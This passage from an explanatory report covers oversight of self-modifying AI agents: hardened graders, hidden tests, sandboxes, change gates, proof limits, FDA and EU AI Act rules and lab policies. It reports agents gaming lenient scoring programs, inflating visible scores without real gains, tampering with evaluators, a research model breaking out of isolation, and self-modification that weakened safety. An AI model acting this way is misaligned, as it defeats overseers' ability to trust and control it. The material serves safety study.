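
People then have to maintain the fixed part. Ganesan repaired bugs in the kernel and added search strategies to it by hand three times, so the system didn't improve entirely on its own.

### Protected evaluators and hidden tests

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending their own earlier code. Its grader treats every submission as potentially hostile. It rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the score. It stops the agent's processes before calculating the score. Because some of the official tests are public, it also uses altered versions that the agent has never seen.

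Such measures protect the score from tampering, but they don't fix a weak test. Ganesan's agents gamed lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single iteration. In three further runs, an agent wrote the scoring program. The kernel tried the program on cases with known answers, a second agent looked for wrong solutions that it would accept, and a third agent rechecked the final result without seeing the program. In one of these runs, the score still favored worse solutions, and none of the checks detected the problem.

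Hidden tests can reveal false gains that a developer would accept if they looked only at the visible score. *SpecBench* (2026) describes experiments in which agents optimised code against a visible score while researchers held back more realistic tasks. The visible score rose without a real gain in 73.8 per cent of GPU kernel optimisations and 46.8 per cent of those on algorithm problems.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that on ordinary programming problems, held-out tests added very little, while a language model judge detected clear cases of gaming well. The tasks may explain the difference, since a reader can often see that a program has cheated on a small exercise, but only a realistic test can show that a fast kernel brings no benefit in use.

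Hidden tests become less secret with use, because every acceptance or rejection reveals something about them. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, the agent that writes each new version sees the private grades of earlier versions, though not the data behind them. A final test that plays no part in selection is therefore still needed.

The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, each because its grade was the best so far. If all 100 agents, including the original, had been equally good and differed only by luck, the second would have had a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on, giving an expected 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, acceptances. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. Better evidence is that the final agent beat the original on four outside benchmarks that had no influence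 on selection. A version from the middle of the run beat the final agent on two of them, although its private grade was lower.

### Isolation, records and limits on change

**Isolated execution** confines an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which its code can't reach other systems. In the hyperagent experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran all generated code in containers with no general internet access and limits on time, memory and computing. They found no harmful behaviour in the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, which used similar precautions. But that result doesn't show how well a sandbox would contain an agent that tried to leave. Isolation also has to be loosened when an agent starts real work, since an agent that repairs a company's software needs access to that software.

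**Lineage records** store every version with its parent and the change between them, which lets people trace a fault and return to an earlier version. Suppose a faulty instruction enters at version 12, and 30 later versions inherit it. Deleting version 12 leaves the fault in all 30. Returning to version 11 removes the fault but also discards every improvement made in those later versions, and it can't undo external actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

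Chen and colleagues note that an attack can succeed through a single path, while a recovery has to cover every place where the same influence could become active again. Even a complete history of changes doesn't show why the final agent works well. Srikanth and colleagues have the full sequence of accepted rewrites but can't tell which parts of the final agent improve its performance and which are unused leftovers.

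**Limits on what may change** restrict the search to parts that people can inspect. The agent in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* may add written rules to its context but not alter its weights, so a person can read and reverse each update. Rules that help separately can interfere with each other, so a further check tests the accumulated set. The checks measure only whether the agent completes tasks reliably, so an update that made it less honest without causing failures could pass.

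### Repairs for agents that became less safe

Shao and colleagues found that several kinds of self-modification reduced safety, and they tried a simple repair for each. The table shows the results as percentages.

| What the agent changed | Repair | Measure | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | More safety training afterwards | Safe responses | 59.5 | 62.75 |
| Memory | Instruction to treat memories only as reference | Acted against the interests of users or others affected | 71.8 | 51.4 |
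| Tools | Instruction to assess downloaded code first | Refused malicious code (Qwen3-235B) | 7.3 | 69.0 |
| Workflow | Instruction to consider safety when combining answers | Produced harmful code on request | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The instruction about downloaded code helped most, perhaps because the model could detect much of the danger once told to look for it. Even with the instruction, the model accepted 31 per cent of the malicious projects. The memory repair also left most of the problem in place, since none of the models behaved this way without memories.

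Three of the four repairs are sentences in a prompt, and an agent that can rewrite its scaffold could later delete them. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues have proposed but not tested an automatic scan for weaknesses and a second check by a language model whenever the agent reuses a tool.

### How much evidence to require

A gate with a 5 per cent chance of accepting each useless change will accept four out of 80 on average, and has a 98 per cent chance of accepting at least one. In Srikanth and colleagues' system, all later rewrites build on a wrongly accepted one, so a single lucky score can misdirect the rest of the run.

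*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) limits the total risk of false acceptances by dividing an error budget among the changes. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among 80 changes at or below 5 per cent, developers can allow each change a 0.0625 per cent chance of error. For an endless series, the allowances have to shrink so that their sum stays below 5 per cent. The method also lets developers look at results during a test without raising the error rate, and it rejects a change when the evidence is unclear.

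This protection makes the gate reject some real improvements. If the measured difference between two versions has a standard error of 5 points, a change must show a gain of about 8 points to pass at an error rate of 5 per cent per change, and about 16 points at 0.0625 per cent. The method reduces this loss by keeping the best solution to a task even when it rejects the change that produced it.

Strict tests may allow an AI system to keep few of the changes it makes to itself. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent running a 27-billion-parameter model tried to improve its own code on four nights and kept an edit on one. That edit had passed five separate tests, and it reduced the number of steps in which the agent did nothing by almost six times the standard error. Agents running two smaller models had one night each and kept no edits. These are too few nights to tell how many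 useful edits the tests rejected.

### When to retest and when to ask a person

The range of requests a change can affect is a better guide to how much retesting it needs than the size of the change, since a six-word standing instruction can affect more requests than a 500-line tool. A change to a tool that the agent uses for one kind of task needs a retest on those tasks. A change to standing instructions, workflow or weights needs the full safety test. So does a new capability such as internet access, which a person should also approve.

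Ganesan's gate rejects any change that touches more than 12 files, lowers the score on any group of test tasks by more than 0.03, or raises cost above 1.5 times that of the current version. It also holds any gain above 0.3 for human review, because a jump that large is suspicious. The gate has little track record so far. The agent tried once to adopt a set of lessons it had written for itself, and the gate rejected the change for costing too much.

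Small changes can also add up when the limits are relative to the current version. Five accepted changes that each raise the cost by half make the agent 7.6 times as expensive, and ten losses of 0.03 amount to 0.3. The gate could prevent this by also comparing each version with a fixed early one, much as Ofria compared digital organisms with their ancestors.

An AI reviewer can help decide which changes a person should read. Wang and colleagues tested several models on planted tampering. The most sensitive general-purpose model, GPT 5.6 Sol, located 86.7 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent of similar harmless edits. The whole test cost $244 with Sol and $7.90 with GPT 5.6 Luna, the cheaper model they used for their main audit, but Luna missed about a quarter of the tampering. A small model trained for the job located 83.4 per cent but flagged 81.2 per cent of the harmless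 edits, so a person would still have had to read almost everything.

Sol had also written the planted edits, which may have made them easier for it to find. But Claude Opus 5 did almost as well, so this advantage is probably small. Wang and colleagues did not test human reviewers on the same changes.

### What proof can offer

All these safeguards rely on samples of behaviour or on someone's judgement. A proof could cover every input, but Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what an automatic procedure can prove. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others don't, such as "never outputs a password". No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

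*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of argument to self-modification. Suppose the current program outputs 0, an improvement is any program that outputs 1, and a gate always decides correctly whether a new program is an improvement. Someone can then write a program that runs the gate on its own code, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. Either decision is wrong, so no such gate can exist. Hiding the gate makes this program harder to write, but it doesn't make the gate correct in every case. Adding randomness doesn't help either.

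The result applies only to a single automatic gate for all possible programs. It doesn't rule out small fixed checkers, restricted kinds of change, or proofs about particular programs. It also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, though this doesn't show that the person will decide correctly.

**Restricting what a system can change** can make a proof easy. Suppose the greenhouse network described at the start may redesign itself freely, but its output reaches the water pump only through a step it can't edit. That step replaces any value below 0 with 0, any value above 1 with 1, and anything that isn't a number with 0. The pump always receives a value between 0 and 1, whatever neurons the network adds. A fixed counter could also cap the daily total. The proof doesn't show that the plants get the right amount of water, and it fails if the network can control the pump another way.

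A **small fixed checker** works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The system can use any code to search for a proof that a change is safe, and people need to trust only the checker and the statement it checks. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the classic example. Moser and colleagues show that such a checker never accepts a false improvement but must miss infinitely many real ones.

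**Time limits** also restore some guarantees. No general method can decide whether a program will ever output 1, but running it for a million steps shows whether it does so in that time. A gate can therefore run a time-limited test on every proposal in a finite list and find one that the test scores as an improvement, if the list contains one.

The time-limited test can still mislead. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the original ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional retest with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

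Work on verified self-modification is at an early stage. Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the theorems describe the limits of gates and don't certify any agent. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) comes closer to a working system. Developers write an automatic acceptance test for each new capability in advance, and the capability can't ship until it passes. At the final stage, a computer-checked proof establishes that the self-modifying loop can't bypass the gate. The proof applies to a model of the system, so someone still has to show that the running code matches it.

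### A release with 80 proposed changes

Suppose a coding agent proposes 80 changes to its own scaffold for its next release. Each test task costs $1, somewhat more than the tool-writing agent in *Live-SWE-agent* cost per problem. The counts below are invented.

| Step | Changes examined | Outcome | Testing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check which files changed | 80 | Blocks 6 that touch the evaluator, logs or permissions | Almost nothing |
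| 10 quick tasks each | 74 | Rejects 24 that no longer work | $740 |
| 50 hidden tasks each | 50 | Rejects 38 without a clear gain | $2,500 |
| 100 affected tasks each | 5 with a narrow reach | Accepts 5 | $500 |
| Full safety test, 500 tasks each | 4 that affect every request | Rejects 2 | $2,000 |
| Full safety test and human approval | 3 that add new powers | Rejects 1 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 new tasks, used once | The combined release | Decides whether to ship | $1,000 |

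The last step is necessary because the nine accepted changes can affect each other. They can be combined in 512 ways, far too many to test, so the developers test only the combination they intend to ship.

An AI reviewer also reads the 12 changes that passed the hidden tasks. If each change contains five harmless edits, and the reviewer has an independent 9.3 per cent chance of flagging each edit, it will wrongly flag about 39 per cent of the changes. That adds three or four human reviews among the nine changes that would not otherwise go to a person. If one of the 12 contains a single planted fault, the reviewer has about a 13 per cent chance of missing it.

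A person spends two hours on each of the three changes that add new powers and half an hour on each of the four flagged changes. They also spend one hour in total on the six blocked changes, because an agent that tries to edit its evaluator may have found a real bug in it. At $100 an hour, these nine hours cost $900. Testing costs $8,240, which brings the total to $9,140, plus a small amount for the AI reviewer. Running the full safety test on all 80 changes would cost $40,000, and a person would need 40 hours to read them all at half an hour each.

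## How do laws and company policies treat a system that changes after approval?

If a regulator approved an earlier version of a system, the law may require the developer to get approval again before releasing a changed version, even if the changes pass every test. Product law is usually written for changes that a person decides on, with time to seek approval first. US medical-device law and the EU's AI Act both make an exception to re-approval for changes that the maker describes in advance. The largest AI companies set their own rules for when to retest a model.

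### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that retrains every month. Under a law from December 2022, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it lists without applying again, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

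A plan has three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change. It also specifies whether the software will install the change automatically or a person will do so.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update, including the score that a new version must reach.
3. The **impact assessment** compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect each other.

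A plan for software that reads chest X-rays might allow retraining four times a year on images from new hospitals. Its protocol might require each new version to find at least 90 per cent of the collapsed lungs in 2,000 images not used in training. The maker can release a version to hospitals if it meets this threshold, but otherwise has to keep the old one.

A plan generally cannot cover changes to the device's intended use or changes too vague to test in advance. The maker of the X-ray software, for example, could not use a plan to make the software diagnose heart disease. The FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific modifications, such as better accuracy after retraining or support for another scanner. A maker who wants to change the plan itself usually has to apply again.

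Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the final guidance covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine learning. The wider scope helps makers of agents, since much of an agent's scaffold is ordinary code. But the guidance is of little use to a maker who can't predict what the agent will write.

The guidance gives no count of devices with a plan. An early example of such a device is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps users capture ultrasound images of the heart.

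The 2022 law also limits gradual drift from one product to the next. US manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA cleared, not one later changed under the plan.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or rank emergency patients. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on accuracy, risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

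Under Article 3 of the Act, a change made after a system reaches the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a customer or another company makes the change, that party takes over the provider's duties.

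Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant.

It is not obvious that an agent that rewrites its code "continues to learn", but one of the Act's recitals describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a new workflow as well as new weights. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

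The EU exception resembles the FDA's plan but requires less outside review. The FDA reviews every plan before the maker can rely on it. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wants its agent to change freely also judges whether it has described the changes well enough.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The table gives the old and new dates as reported by Modulos, which sells AI governance software.

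| High-risk systems | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Under another recital, a significant change in design means the same as a substantial modification.

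### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Since August 2025, the Act has also placed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

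If a model's original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that fine-tunes it becomes a provider only when the fine-tuning uses more than 10²⁵ operations. A typical fine-tuning run of 10²² operations would use about 0.03 per cent of the original amount.

This test is easy to apply, but it does not cover scaffolds. AFlow's new workflow made a model refuse far fewer requests for malicious code, yet it used no training computation. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models partly fills this gap, because providers who sign it agree to update their safety reports when new tools or integrations materially change a model's risks. But that duty falls on the company that made the model, which may not know what a customer's agent has written for itself.

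### What the AI companies promise

Company policies mostly cover the developer's own models, and they treat AI that automates AI research as a separate danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold that the company reaches if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold improvement.

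Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a filing on 10 November 2026. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic does not consider that model to have met the threshold.

METR, an outside reviewer, had already judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic's forecasts for future models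 remain confidential, so outsiders can't check the November decision.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. When Anthropic decides what a Risk Report must cover, any internal model that runs large-scale, fully autonomous research counts as posing such risks.

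None of these triggers mentions a change of scaffold. The 2024 version of the policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The current version depends more on Anthropic's judgement of what is significant.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for a new assessment when significant new features mean that earlier safety findings no longer reasonably apply, a rule that could cover scaffolds. It also sets two thresholds for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research, and OpenAI would then need adequate safeguards during development even if it never planned to release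 the model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for faster AI progress and for fully automated research teams. It requires a further risk assessment if a later version of a released model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI described how it reviews a model as more people and systems come into contact with it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, a safety review must cover both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

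During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Use by staff is much riskier, since the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before allowing staff to use the model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests and brings in outside testers for the most capable models.

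OpenAI tightened these rules after a research model broke out of isolation in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A smaller failure followed on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. A central control can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people need to decide to give it.

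The stages govern where people use a model, but a model can also change within a stage. For training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* therefore proposes structured safety documentation before a reinforcement learning run starts and again before it continues. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member must write a dissenting report, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and a new problem that may undermine the safety argument triggers a plan to pause all affected runs. A comparable rule for deployed agents would require a pause whenever an agent's new code invalidated part of its safety case.

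### An agent that rewrites its workflow overnight

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency, using a foundation model from one of these companies. Each night the agent tests new workflows on last month's cases and installs the one with the best score. One night it replaces a single call to the model with three calls and a step that chooses among the answers. Doctors use the new version the next morning, though nobody has reviewed it.

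Such an agent would probably count as a medical device in the US, and the EU lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The table assumes that the EU duties already apply.

| Overnight change | US device law | EU AI Act | Model company's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three model calls instead of one, within a range the vendor declared | Allowed if the plan lists it and the new version passes the plan's tests | Not substantial if the initial assessment covered it | No new test |
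| A web-search tool the vendor did not declare | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance | New test only if the company considers the change significant |
| Ranking patients for intensive care as well | New application, because the intended use changes | New assessment, because the intended purpose changes | Same as for the search tool |

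The vendor has most of the work under both laws. It must define the permitted workflows before approval and stop the agent from installing any others. If it allows one to five model calls, three orders for the remaining steps and four fixed instructions for choosing an answer, there are 60 possible workflows, few enough to test in advance. If the agent may write its own instructions, the vendor can't list every possible workflow, and a plan that only permits the agent to "improve its workflow" is unlikely to be specific enough for the FDA.

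Under the EU definition, an undeclared change is substantial only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose. The vendor often can't know whether it does without testing the new version, so in practice the vendor has to hold back each undeclared rewrite until someone has checked it, even if most turn out to need no new assessment.

Under the Act, the hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the agent, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent has become dangerous, it must tell the vendor and suspend use. A nightly rewrite makes oversight harder, because staff who learned the agent's weaknesses on Monday may be using a different workflow on Tuesday. The Act does not expressly require the vendor to tell them each morning what has changed.

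It is also unclear who counts as making a modification that the agent wrote. The Act transfers the provider's duties to a hospital that makes a substantial modification. If the vendor shipped the agent with nightly rewriting switched on, the vendor should remain responsible. If the hospital switched it on against the instructions, the hospital probably becomes the provider. If the vendor offered rewriting as an option and the hospital chose the score that guided the rewriting, both contributed to the change, and the definition doesn't divide responsibility between them.

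An agent sold before the EU duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so one undeclared rewrite in January 2028 could end the exemption. The vendor may also be unable to rely on the exception for planned changes, because that exception depends on an initial conformity assessment, which an exempt agent may never have had.

The company that supplies the model would probably do nothing, because its model hasn't changed. Anthropic's triggers concern the capabilities and risks of its own models, and OpenAI's staged reviews take place before a model reaches the public. That might change if the agent worked inside one of these companies and rewrote the workflow it used for AI research. If it ran large-scale, fully autonomous research at Anthropic, the company would have to cover the agent's model in its next Risk Report. But that report could appear months later, after the agent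 had rewritten itself more than a hundred times, and the policy doesn't specify which of those versions Anthropic has to test.
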